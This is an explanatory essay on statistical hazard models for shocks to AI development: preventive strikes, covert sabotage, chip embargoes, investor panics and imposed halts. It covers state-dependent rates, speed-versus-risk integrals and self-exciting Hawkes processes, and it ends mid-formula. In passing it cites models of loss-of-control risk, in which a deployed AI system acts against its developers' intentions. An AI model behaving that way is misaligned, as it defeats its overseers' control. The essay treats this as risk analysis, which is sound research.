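# Hazard models for disruptions triggered by AI capability: state-dependent rates, self-excitation, regime switching and sabotage races

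## What a hazard rate is and what it adds to a model of AI takeoff

A hazard model is a statistical model of events that come suddenly and at an uncertain time, such as a death, an engine failure or a war. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given everything that has happened so far. Actuaries and engineers rely on hazard models, but AI forecasters mostly don't, although they build detailed quantitative models of AI takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI systems take over more and more of the work of AI research and progress speeds up as a result. Takeoff models describe how computing power ("compute"), algorithms and automation reinforce one another. They produce smooth curves and leave out sudden disruptions such as a data centre fire or a government ban on chip exports.

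Events like these are shocks, meaning they suddenly interrupt or redirect AI development. They would be easy to add to a takeoff model if they struck at random, but they are much harder to add if AI progress makes them more likely, for instance because a state attacks when it sees itself falling behind.

### What takeoff models compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) uses a projected path for a leading AI company's compute and human workforce to forecast how far AI systems can automate and accelerate software research. The date when coding becomes fully automated depends mainly on extrapolating the length of the coding tasks AI systems can finish. The systems then improve at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until they match the best human researcher. After that, they improve themselves without human help, and progress either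 accelerates rapidly or slows until more compute arrives. The project runs the model many times with different parameter values (a Monte Carlo simulation), and the results vary widely because the parameters are uncertain. No single run includes sudden events from outside the model.

The mechanics are easier to see in a version with 8 parameters instead of 33, from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.) Software efficiency $S$ grows as

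$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

where $L$ is human labour, $C$ is compute and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much extra labour and compute help, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Since $f$ itself rises with $C \times S$, the "effective compute" of the best system, better software automates more research, which yields better software.

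The modeller writes down $L$ and $C$ in advance. METR assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. A strike that destroyed half the data centres would suddenly halve $C$, but nothing in the equations can cause such a strike. This omission shows in METR's conclusion that any reasonable model will have AI overtake human researchers by the end of 2035, provided that progress doesn't stall and nobody slows it on purpose.

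*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) broadened the scope to the whole economy. In this model, built at the research group Epoch AI, an imaginary planner divides world output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximise consumption over time. The baseline is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same path. Users can switch on uncertainty, but only about how much of the economy's work a given amount of compute can automate. They can also cap the size of training runs, which amounts to imposing a halt by hand. The published list of limitations includes the lack of data constraints, crude labour markets and the absence of strategic behaviour among AI firms, but does not mention wars or embargoes.

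*GATE* does contain one hazard rate. Its compute stock wears out at 0.3 a year, a figure that Erdil and colleagues took from the failure records of 18,688 graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer. The chips lasted about 2.8 years on average. Across that many chips, random failures average out to steady depreciation. This averaging leaves out shocks, in which a large part of the stock fails at once.

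These omissions are at least partly deliberate. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a predecessor of the AI Futures Model, explicitly assumed no large catastrophes, no government or self-imposed slowdown and no significant supply chain disruption. Lifland and Jurkovic accounted for geopolitics only afterwards, using judgement. Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that outperforms the best human coders, and his final forecast, which also allowed for factors outside the models, was 2030. Readers can't tell from that figure how much of the difference is due to the risk of war and how much to ordinary doubt about the models.

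The group has since made the exclusion explicit. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that they had been unclear about whether they were forecasting the actual world. Their forecasts now assume that things go as fast as is technically feasible. This is a respectable choice and makes the forecasts easier to interpret, but anyone who wants an actual date also has to estimate how likely that condition is to hold and what happens if it fails. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* similarly argues that leaving out external shocks is reasonable, but that forecasters should flag the omission and ideally say how likely the shocks are.

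### Hazard rate, cumulative hazard and survival

Write the hazard rate at time $t$ as $\lambda(t)$. Over a very short interval $dt$, the chance of a shock is $\lambda(t)\,dt$. The cumulative hazard is the rate added up over a period:

$$\Lambda(T) = \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt$$

The survival probability is the chance that no shock occurs during the period. If we divide the period into short slices, the chance of getting through each slice without a shock is $1 - \lambda(t)\,dt$, and the product of these chances approaches $e^{-\Lambda(T)}$ as the slices get shorter.

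At a constant rate of 5% a year, the cumulative hazard over ten years is 0.5, the survival probability is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, and the chance of at least one shock is 39%. This is less than 50% because 0.5 is the average number of shocks in a decade, and some decades have more than one. A hazard rate is not a probability, so it can exceed one. At a rate of 2 a year, the chance of at least one shock within a year is 86%.

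### Why a discount after the run fails

Some shocks, such as a solar flare or a pandemic, could halt chip production but have nothing to do with AI. A constant hazard rate is a fair first description of these, and it lets a modeller run the takeoff model without shocks and correct the answer at the end. At a rate of 5% a year, the chance of going ten years without a shock is 61%, whatever AI does in that time.

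The risk of other shocks depends on the date. China's military turns 100 in 2027, a year that some observers treat as its target for being ready to fight over Taiwan. The Taiwan post quoted odds from the prediction market Manifold of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027, which it called a bit high, and 37% for one before 2030. Taken at face value, those odds give a 78% chance of reaching 2028 without an invasion and a 63% chance of reaching 2030 without one. The cumulative hazard for the two years between is therefore $\ln(0.78/0.63) \approx 0.21$, or about 11% a year. The rate varies from year to year but is the same for every capability path, so a correction at the end still works. The market odds don't show how much of the 11% would remain in a world without AI. The post argues that a decent part would, since China has reasons to move on Taiwan before either government takes advanced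 AI seriously.

The method fails when the hazard rate depends on AI progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate is 1% a year until AI passes some threshold of capability and 20% a year after that, and that we start counting in January 2027. In a fast run of the takeoff model, AI passes the threshold in January 2029 and fully automates AI research a year later. In a slow run, it passes the threshold in January 2032 and fully automates AI research in January 2036.

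| | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shock before January 2032 | 46% | 5% |
| Chance of a shock before AI research is fully automated | 20% | 57% |

No single discount fits both runs. The fast run needs the larger discount for a question about a fixed date, because it has spent more time above the threshold by then, but the smaller one for a question about a fixed milestone, because it has spent less time above the threshold when it gets there. Forecasters do apply date-based corrections. In the August 2026 update, Halstead lowered his model's 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. That method is fine for his purpose, which was to allow for things the model leaves out rather than for shocks, but it would treat fast and slow runs alike if applied to shocks that AI progress sets off.

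A modeller could fix this much by computing the probability of a first shock separately for each stored run and then averaging those probabilities over the runs. This works because the path is the undisturbed one until the first shock. Averaging the cumulative hazards first gives the wrong answer. If the two runs above are equally likely, it gives a 28% chance of a shock by January 2032 instead of 26%.

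After the first shock, the stored path is wrong. If an attack halves the leader's compute in the middle of 2029 in the fast run, full automation is delayed. AI may then stay above the threshold for several more years before full automation, with the rate at 20% a year. Or the damage may push the leader back below the threshold, in which case the rival relaxes and the rate falls to 1%. Later risk is very different in the two cases. To find out which one follows, the modeller has to run the shocks and the capability path together, with each updating the other.

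### Which events to count

Five types of shock cover most of what people worry about. The definitions in the last column, including their thresholds, are illustrative. A modeller has to choose specific definitions but could defend different ones.

| Type | How AI progress could trigger it | What would count, and from which day |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive attack | A state that is falling behind strikes while it still can, expecting the leader to become too strong to resist. | Open armed force that takes at least 1% of a country's AI compute offline for 30 days; the day of the first strike |
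| Covert sabotage | A rival unwilling to risk open war secretly damages a project that looks close to a breakthrough. | Hidden interference that costs a leading developer at least 30 days of work; the day the damage began |
| Export cut-off | A government that has come to see AI as a weapon stops the flow of chips to a competitor. | A ban or blockade that removes at least 10% of a country's supply of advanced chips; the day it takes effect |
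| Financial panic | Progress slows after investors have paid for a boom, and they pull out together. | A fall of 40% within 90 days in an index of AI companies' shares; the day it passes 40% |
| Imposed halt | A new system alarms a government enough that it orders developers to stop. | A binding order that stops the largest training runs for at least 90 days; the day it takes force |

A rate is a count of events divided by the time at risk, so it can't be calculated until the event is defined. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, is also played as a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments and companies. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan happens in some, and a few end in world war. The share of games with a "shock" is therefore anywhere from a few per cent to 100%, depending on how severe an event must be to count. Prediction markets have the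 same problem. The Manifold odds on Taiwan probably leave out blockades, according to the Taiwan post, and markets on more limited conflicts gave higher figures. Most events above a low cut-off hardly matter to AI progress, but a cut-off high enough to exclude them leaves almost no data.

The modeller needs accurate dates to match each event to the state of AI at the time. Sabotage is awkward to date because it may be discovered months after it happens. If a developer finds in September that someone corrupted a training run in March, and effective compute is growing tenfold a year, using the wrong month changes the capability reading by a factor of about three.

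The definitions must also specify what counts as one event. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a short forum scenario, describes China taking Taiwan and waging economic warfare that ends the American AI boom. This could be modelled as one very large shock, or as an attack that triggers a cut-off, which then triggers a panic. Either description can work, but a modeller who includes the panic in the size of the invasion and also lets invasions trigger panics counts the same damage twice.

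### The parameters a full model needs

Each type of event needs six parameters, so five types need 30, almost as many as the 33 that METR counted in the whole AI Futures Model. Those 30 still don't capture any differences in which types tend to trigger which others.

- Baseline rate: how many shocks per year would come if no earlier shock were adding to the risk, at some reference state of AI.
- Sensitivity to the state variable: how much the rate changes with AI progress. The state variable can be the capability level of the best systems, how fast that level is rising, or how far ahead a rival believes the leader to be, and the shape of the relationship is a separate choice.
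- Contagion: how many further shocks one shock directly triggers, on average.
- Memory time: how long the extra risk after a shock typically lasts.
- Shock size: how much compute, labour or money disappears. In METR's equation this is the drop in $C$ or $L$.
- Recovery time: how long development takes to get back to where it would have been. For the loss of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chipmaking, the Taiwan post cites one estimate of 20 months for other firms to catch up, and another in which world microprocessor output stays at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

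## Making the hazard depend on capability level, growth rate or perceived lead

A takeoff model gives a path for AI capability, and a hazard function turns that path into a rate of shocks. The modeller must choose which feature of the path the rate responds to, and how steeply. Several choices look equally reasonable and would fit the same history about equally well, but faster progress makes a shock on the way to very capable AI more likely under some of them and less likely under others.

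The capability level $x$ is measured in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) of effective compute above the starting point. The growth rate $g$ is in OOM per year, and the perceived lead $\hat{L}$ is how many OOM ahead a rival believes the leader is. The parameter values in the worked examples are illustrative.

### Functional forms and the beliefs they express

| Form | Hazard rate | Belief |
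|---|---|---|
| Exponential in the level | $a e^{bx}$ | Every further OOM multiplies the danger by the same factor |
| Jump at a threshold | $\lambda_0$ below $x^*$, $\lambda_1$ above it | One particular capability changes what a rival or a government is willing to do |
| S-curve | $\lambda_{\max} / (1 + e^{-k(x - x^*)})$ | Danger climbs as more actors take AI seriously, then levels off |
| Proportional to growth | $c g$ | Each step forward carries its own risk, however quickly it comes |
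| More than proportional to growth | $c g^{\zeta}$ with $\zeta > 1$ | Institutions can absorb slow change but not fast change |
| Perceived lead | $a e^{b\hat{L}}$ | A rival acts on how far behind it thinks it is |

The exponential is the default. Since $x$ is a logarithm, a rate exponential in $x$ is a power of compute. With a slope $b$ of 0.8, each OOM multiplies the rate by 2.2, so a rate of 2% a year becomes 22% a year after 3 OOM. After 6 OOM it is 2.4 shocks a year, which is hard to believe for something like a blockade. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), shows how steeply this form can rise. In its model of an 18-month takeoff, the hazard of losing control of AI climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

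A hazard that jumps at a threshold suits shocks that depend on one capability. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, lists "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" among the features of AI most likely to matter between states. Missile submarines, for example, deter attack because they are hard to find. If AI made them easy to find, the risk of war could change within months. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a hazard that is zero until capability exceeds safety, may jump at that point, and then rises as the gap widens.

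The S-curve fixes the exponential's worst flaw, unbounded growth, by capping the hazard rate. Only a few governments could order a blockade or a chip ban, which limits how high the rate can climb. Averaging over jumps at uncertain thresholds also produces something like an S-curve. In a simulation, it is better to draw one threshold per run and keep the jump. A run that has passed a given level without a shock is then more likely to have a high threshold, and a fixed S-curve loses that information.

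People who worry about the speed of AI progress usually worry that people won't adapt fast enough. In interviews with 25 participants for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the fear that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it came up in 17 transcripts. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on regulating risky technologies, notes that scaling up slowly allows time for laws, institutions and technical safeguards. Both points favour a hazard rate that rises with $g$.

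For financial panic, the growth term should have the opposite sign, because a slowdown triggers the panic. The hazard should rise as growth falls further below what investors expected, for example as $a e^{b(g_e - g)}$, where $g$ is actual growth and $g_e$ is expected growth.

### How speed changes the risk of a passage

Suppose AI goes from capability level $x_0$ to $x_1$ without slipping back. The cumulative hazard over this passage is $\Lambda = \int \lambda\, dt$. At growth rate $g$, crossing a small stretch of capability $dx$ takes $dt = dx/g$ years. Substituting gives

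$$\Lambda = \int_{x_0}^{x_1} \frac{\lambda}{g}\, dx$$

The integrand is the risk per OOM, or shocks per year divided by OOM per year. If $\lambda$ depends only on the level, a higher $g$ makes this ratio smaller and the passage safer. If $\lambda = cg$, the growth rate cancels and $\Lambda = c(x_1 - x_0)$ at any speed. If $\lambda$ rises more than proportionally with $g$, the ratio increases with $g$ and faster progress is more dangerous.

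Take a passage of 3 OOM, which lasts three years at 1 OOM a year and one year at 3 OOM a year.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of a shock at 1 OOM a year | Chance of a shock at 3 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02\,e^{0.8x}$ | 22% | 8% |
| $0.08\,g$ | 21% | 21% |
| $0.08\,g^2$ | 21% | 51% |

For the exponential form, the integral of the rate over capability is $0.025 \times (e^{2.4} - 1) \approx 0.25$. Dividing by the growth rate $g$ gives a cumulative hazard of 0.25 on the slow path and 0.084 on the fast one. For the squared form, the cumulative hazard is $0.08 \times g \times 3$, or 0.24 on the slow path and 0.72 on the fast one.

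Someone who had only seen progress at 1 OOM a year would have almost no basis for choosing among these three rates, because they give nearly the same risk at that pace. At three times the pace, the exponential cuts the risk by almost two thirds and the squared form more than doubles it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to add shocks to takeoff models, which are mostly about progress much faster than any on record.

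This result concerns milestones, and the fast path can still be riskier over a fixed period. In the earlier comparison of fast and slow runs, the chance of a shock in the first year under the exponential rate is 3% on the slow path and 8% on the fast one.

The total risk also depends on what happens after the passage. Suppose AI stays at 3 OOM once it gets there, and the rate stays at 22% a year. By the end of the third year, the chance of a shock is 41% on the fast path and 22% on the slow one. So if the hazard depends on capability level, speed reduces the total risk only if the danger ends or shrinks after the passage, perhaps because the leader has become too strong to attack. This is plausible for some shocks but may well not hold for others, such as those driven by a government's fear of very capable AI.

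Real takeoff paths also change pace. A path that takes two and a half years over the first 1.5 OOM and six months over the rest lasts three years, the same as the steady slow path. On this path, the exponential rate gives a 15% chance of a shock instead of 22%, because AI spends less time at the most hazardous levels. The squared rate gives 35% instead of 21%, and the proportional rate still gives 21%.

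Another drawback of the squared form is that its result depends on the period over which the modeller averages growth. If a year's progress of 1 OOM all arrives in one quarter, around a big model release, growth is 4 OOM a year for that quarter and zero for the other three. The cumulative hazard for the year is then 0.32, compared with 0.08 if the progress is spread evenly. The proportional form gives 0.08 either way. Anyone using a steeper-than-proportional form therefore has to pick an averaging window as well as an exponent. The window should probably match how fast the relevant people react, which is days for investors and months or years for legislatures.

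### State risk and transition risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) derives the same integral for the risk that technology destroys civilisation. It distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from existing technology, so it builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous state. Transition risk comes from developing new technology. As examples of transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 slides list a frontier virology lab and building an AI with an unknown but immediate impact.

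Their general hazard function multiplies a term for the technology level by a power of the speed of development. In OOM, a version of it is

$$\lambda = a e^{bx} g^{\zeta}, \qquad \Lambda = a \int_{x_0}^{x_1} e^{bx} g^{\zeta - 1}\, dx$$

Pure state risk has $\zeta = 0$. Acceleration lowers the risk of a passage if $\zeta$ is below 1, does not change it if $\zeta$ equals 1, and raises it if $\zeta$ is above 1. The economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of growth assumes $\zeta = 1$, so six pulls of the trigger carry the same total risk whether they take an afternoon or a year.

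A mixture of the two kinds can have a safest speed. If the hazard rate is $s + cg^2$, the risk per OOM is $s/g + cg$, which is lowest at $g = \sqrt{s/c}$. With $s = 0.08$ and $c = 0.02$, the safest speed is 2 OOM a year, where a 3 OOM passage carries a 21% chance of a shock. At 1 or 4 OOM a year, the chance is 26%. The revised version of the paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) generalises this. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), it says that a hazard convex in the rate of experimentation can make the risk-minimising growth rate finite, but that rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The revised abstract adds that this rate "may easily be high".

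That optimism applies less readily to wars and embargoes than the mathematics does. Much of it depends on a planner who gives up consumption for safety, and gives up more when progress is faster. Once the planner starts doing this, the exponent at which acceleration becomes harmful rises from 1 to $1 + \beta/(\gamma - 1)$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly the hazard responds to the planner's sacrifices and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation ($\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1.5$), the break-even exponent is 5. They warn that their functional form makes it too easy to guard against many risks at once. A bigger difficulty for disruptions is that there is no single planner. Two rival states each look after their own safety, and one of them may be the source of the danger.

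To decide which kind of risk fits a given shock, it helps to imagine that growth halts for a thousand years, a test proposed by a commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. In the model under discussion, the hazard rate would stay constant throughout. The commenter expected it to fall close to zero, since nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies.

If every developer froze its capabilities tomorrow, covert sabotage would probably continue, because a rival's agents would still be inside the leader's data centres and would have new opportunities every month. Sabotage is therefore mostly state risk. A halt ordered by a government alarmed at a new system looks more like transition risk, because a freeze would mean no new systems to alarm officials. The exponent would be about 1 if officials assess each new model separately, and higher if models arrive faster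 than officials can assess them. Export cut-offs seem to be a mixture, because new systems prompt governments to review their policy, but a diplomatic quarrel can also produce a ban when capabilities haven't changed.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies the same reasoning to loss of control. Part of the danger accumulates over time, because a model in use has repeated opportunities to be misused or to act against its developers' intentions. Another part accumulates with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself.

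### Protection that builds up with time

The clean division by speed breaks down if the world is getting safer in the meantime. Gan's hazard rate has a term for this:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right] e^{-S}$$

$F$ is capability on a scale from 0 to 1, $\dot{F}$ is its growth rate, $h$ is state risk and $k$ is transition risk per unit of capability. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. In Gan's scenario, based on rough judgments from the AI Futures Project, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, split equally between state risk and transition risk.

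If the developer moved twice as fast through every level with the same safety knowledge at each, only the state half of the cumulative hazard would shrink, and the 75% would fall to 65%. But safety knowledge in this scenario grows with calendar time, and each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so a faster developer reaches every level knowing less about safety. With Gan's functions, the probability comes to about 87%, so speed now raises the total risk instead of lowering it, even though neither kind of risk has an exponent above 1.

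A pause has the opposite effect through the same mechanism. Transition risk stops during a pause and state risk continues, but a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the early systems aren't very dangerous. The extra year of safety research then removes 64% of the hazard that follows. Nobody has measured this benefit; Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the pause would bring the risk down to 40%, the AI Futures Project's guess for a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

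Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an extreme case in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while technology grows more dangerous. Civilisation has some chance of surviving permanently if technology grows slowly enough, but that chance falls to zero if technology is sped up past the schedule.

For disruptions, the protective stock could consist of hardened data centres, spare chips, crisis hotlines and inspection agreements. A term for this stock probably captures the worry about adaptation better than a power of $g$ does, because the danger then lasts until the defences catch up instead of disappearing the moment progress stops. That is closer to what people seem to mean when they say that institutions are falling behind. However, the modeller has to track and calibrate another quantity.

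### Perceived lead and errors in it

A state considering a preventive attack may care more about how far it has fallen behind than about how capable the best AI is. The simplest model makes the hazard rate exponential in the perceived lead. This assumes the outcome of the rival's reasoning instead of deriving it, and also assumes that a larger lead is always more dangerous. If attacking is no longer worthwhile for a rival that is very far behind, the rate should peak and then decline as the lead grows.

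*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "lead": the capability gap, the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now), and the catch-up time (how long the follower would need if the leader stopped). In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, because it gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source runs out as the gap closes. If both sides pause, the capability gap stays the same but compute keeps growing, so after two years a follower that secretly resumed work could catch up in under six months.

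Whether faster growth raises or lowers the chance of a shock can depend on whether the lead is held fixed in months or in OOM. Suppose the rate is $0.04\,e^{1.5L}$ a year, where $L$ is the lead in OOM, and the rival stays six months behind. At 1 OOM a year, the lead is 0.5 OOM and the chance of a shock over 3 OOM of growth is 22%. At 3 OOM a year, the lead is 1.5 OOM and the chance rises to 32%. If the rival instead stays 0.5 OOM behind, the faster growth lowers the chance from 22% to 8%. Uncertainty about the lag also matters more when growth is faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of the runner-up. That range spans a third of an OOM at 1 OOM a year, but a full OOM at 3 OOM a year, which changes the rate by a factor of 4.5.

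The rival doesn't observe the true lead. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Suppose the rival's estimate is the true lead plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. With an exponential hazard, the average rate is

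$$E\left[a e^{b\hat{L}}\right] = a e^{bL} \times e^{b^2\sigma^2/2}$$

With a slope $b$ of 1.5 and an error $\sigma$ of 0.5 OOM, the second factor is $e^{0.28} \approx 1.32$, so errors that average out to zero still raise the average rate by about a third. This is because overestimating the lead raises the rate more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. A 0.5 OOM overestimate multiplies the rate by 2.1, while a 0.5 OOM underestimate multiplies it by 0.47.

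How much these errors add to the chance of a shock depends on how long they last. Suppose the rate would be 5% a year if the rival knew the true lead, which gives a 39% chance of at least one shock in ten years. If the rival's error changes quickly, with each new intelligence report, the chance rises to 48%. If the rival keeps the same error for the whole decade, the chance rises only to 42%. This is because only the first shock counts, so further shocks from a badly alarmed rival don't offset the low rate of a complacent one. Simulations should therefore specify how long the error lasts as well as how large it is.

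If the hazard jumps at a threshold, secrecy that makes the rival misjudge the lead can raise or lower the hazard, depending on the true lead. Suppose the rate is 1% a year while the rival believes the lead is below 1 OOM and 20% a year above that, again with an error of 0.5 OOM. If the true lead is 0.7 OOM, the rival sometimes wrongly believes that the leader has crossed the threshold, and the average rate rises from 1% to 6%. If the true lead is 1.3 OOM, the rival sometimes misses the crossing, and the average rate falls from 20% to 15%.

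Bias in the rival's estimates and the way it handles uncertainty can each outweigh the effect of the error's spread. With a slope of 1.5, consistently underestimating the lead by 0.19 OOM is enough to cancel the increase of a third. The calculation so far also assumes that the rival takes noisy reports at face value. A more careful analyst would adjust each report towards what seemed likely beforehand, and the resulting estimates would vary less than the true lead does. If the analyst's remaining uncertainty is 0.5 OOM, the rate averaged over all possible true leads is then about a quarter lower than with perfect information. That error raises the hazard is therefore a reasonable default assumption for an excitable rival and a steep exponential, but not a general rule for models.

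### Observations that would favour each variable

The three state variables produce different patterns in a record of shocks. If the level drives the rate, shocks continue at the same yearly rate when progress stalls. Two periods at the same level should then have similar counts per year, even if AI advanced quickly in one and slowly in the other. If the rate is proportional to growth, the count per OOM stays stable, and shocks subside when progress stalls. If the count per OOM rises with the speed of progress, that suggests an exponent above 1 or defences that take time to build.

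The effect of perceived lead is the most distinctive of the three, because perceived lead can change when the capability of the best AI does not. For example, a laggard's surprise release or a leaked assessment of a secret project changes a rival's beliefs overnight. If threats, sabotage or export controls reliably follow such news, that is good evidence for a rate based on perceived lead. If they follow the leader's releases regardless of what the rival has achieved, a rate based on level or growth is the better choice.

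Capability level fits best where existing systems give someone a standing reason or opportunity to act, as with sabotage. Growth rate fits better where each new system forces a decision, or where officials can't keep up. Perceived lead fits shocks that a rival chooses deliberately, above all preventive attacks, but it is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires judging what governments believed at the time.

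Steadily accelerating progress is poor evidence for any particular form of the hazard, because capability, growth and the leader's margin in OOM can all rise together, and almost any of the forms can then account for a rise in shocks. Stalls, pauses and sudden catch-ups distinguish the forms much better. Without such episodes, a modeller can at least run the takeoff model with $\zeta$ set to 0, 1 and 2, each scaled to give the same risk at today's pace, and report how much the results differ.

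## Letting one shock raise the chance of the next: Hawkes processes

The hazard functions in the previous section depend only on AI progress, so at a given state of AI, an attack is as likely the day after another attack as after ten quiet years. That seems implausible, because a government that discovers sabotage may retaliate or stop exporting chips, and either response could frighten investors. The standard way to model these knock-on effects is a Hawkes process, introduced by Alan Hawkes in 1971, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how seismologists adopted the process to model aftershocks and how it later spread to finance and many other fields.

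### Parents and offspring

In the most common version, the rate of shocks is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \frac{n}{\tau}\, e^{-(t - t_i)/\tau}$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline rate and the $t_i$ are the dates of past shocks. Each shock immediately adds $n/\tau$ to the rate. The addition then fades over the memory time $\tau$, after which 37% of it is left. Statisticians call the function inside the sum the kernel. The area under it is $n$, the branching ratio.

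A family tree gives the same process and makes $n$ easier to understand. Some shocks arrive from outside at the baseline rate, like immigrants to a country. Every shock, whatever its origin, then has a random number of offspring, $n$ on average, which arrive after an average delay of $\tau$. The offspring have offspring of their own. An immigrant therefore has on average $n$ children, $n^2$ grandchildren and so on, and the whole cluster, including the immigrant, has an average size of

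$$1 + n + n^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-n}$$

provided that $n$ is below 1. The long-run rate of shocks is $\mu/(1-n)$.

With a baseline of 0.1 shocks a year, a branching ratio of 0.5 and a memory time of six months, a shock after a quiet period lifts the rate from 0.1 to 1.1 a year. These values, like all the shock parameters in this section, are illustrative. Over the next six months, the cumulative hazard is $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times (1 - e^{-1}) \approx 0.37$, so the chance of another shock is about 31%, compared with 5% from the baseline alone. The long-run average rate is 0.2 shocks a year, twice the baseline.

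Contagion doesn't change the chance of a first shock. Starting from a quiet period, the chance of at least one shock in ten years is 63% in this example, whether or not shocks trigger one another. A forecaster who knew only the long-run average of 0.2 shocks a year and treated shocks as independent would estimate 86%. That estimate is too high because, for a given average, contagion concentrates shocks in fewer, worse decades. Contagion therefore matters little for forecasting whether AI development will be interrupted at all, but a lot for forecasting how long it will be interrupted.

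The results become very sensitive as $n$ approaches 1. With the same baseline and memory time:

| Branching ratio | Average cluster size | Long-run rate per year | Typical length of a crisis | Shocks that trigger nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 year | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 years | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.0 | 5 years | 41% |

A crisis outlasts the memory time $\tau$ because each shock can trigger more shocks, so the extra risk after a shock fades over $\tau/(1-n)$ on average. At a branching ratio of $n = 0.9$, 41% of clusters are a single shock, but the standard deviation of cluster size is 30, so a few very large crises account for most of the average of 10. A modeller who reports only the average delay from shocks would miss this variation.

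### Other shapes for the extra risk

The exponential kernel is popular mostly because it is convenient, since the modeller only needs to track the total extra risk remaining from past shocks. But it makes the danger greatest on the day of the shock, which suits a financial panic better than a retaliatory operation that takes months to prepare. Laub and colleagues mention using the gamma distribution to build in a delay. They also describe the power-law kernel from seismology, which fades slowly enough to model aftershocks that can continue for a decade or more after a large earthquake. The risk from grudges between states might fade just as slowly.

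Crises can also end abruptly, for example with a settlement. In *Modeling Event Dynamics by Self-Exciting Processes with Random Memory* (2026), each event puts the system into a "hot" state, which has a higher event rate and ends abruptly after a random time.

In earthquake models, the average number of further events that an earthquake directly triggers rises exponentially with its magnitude. A model of AI disruptions seems to need something similar, since a strike that destroys a tenth of a country's compute will surely provoke more further shocks than the loss of a month's work at one company. The branching ratio is then an average over shocks of all sizes, and a few large ones may account for most of it.

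### Branching ratios above one

If each shock triggers more than one other on average, the process has no steady long-run rate. Statisticians often call this an explosion. *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026), for example, uses that word for any branching ratio of 1 or more. The term is misleading, because it suggests infinitely many events in a finite time. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, shows that the event rate grows exponentially but stays finite over any finite period. Starting from quiet, the expected rate is

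$$m(t) = \mu\, \frac{n\, e^{(n-1)t/\tau} - 1}{n-1}$$

With a branching ratio of 1.2 and the same baseline and memory time as before, the rate reaches 3.9 shocks a year after five years and 32 after ten. With a ratio of 1, the rate grows linearly and reaches 1.1 shocks a year after five years.

A rate of 32 blockades a year is not believable, but a takeoff model covers a limited period, so $n$ doesn't have to stay below 1 throughout. A crisis could plausibly push it above 1 for a few months, until the parties negotiate or have no further actions to take against each other. Sornette reconstructs an episode of this kind in the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea. One group of hospital patients infected about 3.9 others each, but patients who fell ill from 28 May onward infected fewer than one each, even though the number of new cases had yet to peak. A fit that assumes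 a constant branching ratio can hide such an episode.

How bad an episode gets depends on the memory time $\tau$ as well as the branching ratio $n$, because the exponential growth rate is $(n-1)/\tau$. At a branching ratio of 1.5, shocks become about 2.7 times as frequent after a year if the memory time is six months, and about 400 times as frequent if it is one month. Clusters can still die out by themselves when the ratio is above 1, and at 1.2 about 69% of them do.

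### Several kinds of shock that excite one another

With several types of shock, each type has its own baseline, and a matrix replaces the single branching ratio. The entry $n_{jk}$ is the average number of type $k$ shocks that one type $j$ shock directly triggers. The rate for type $k$ is

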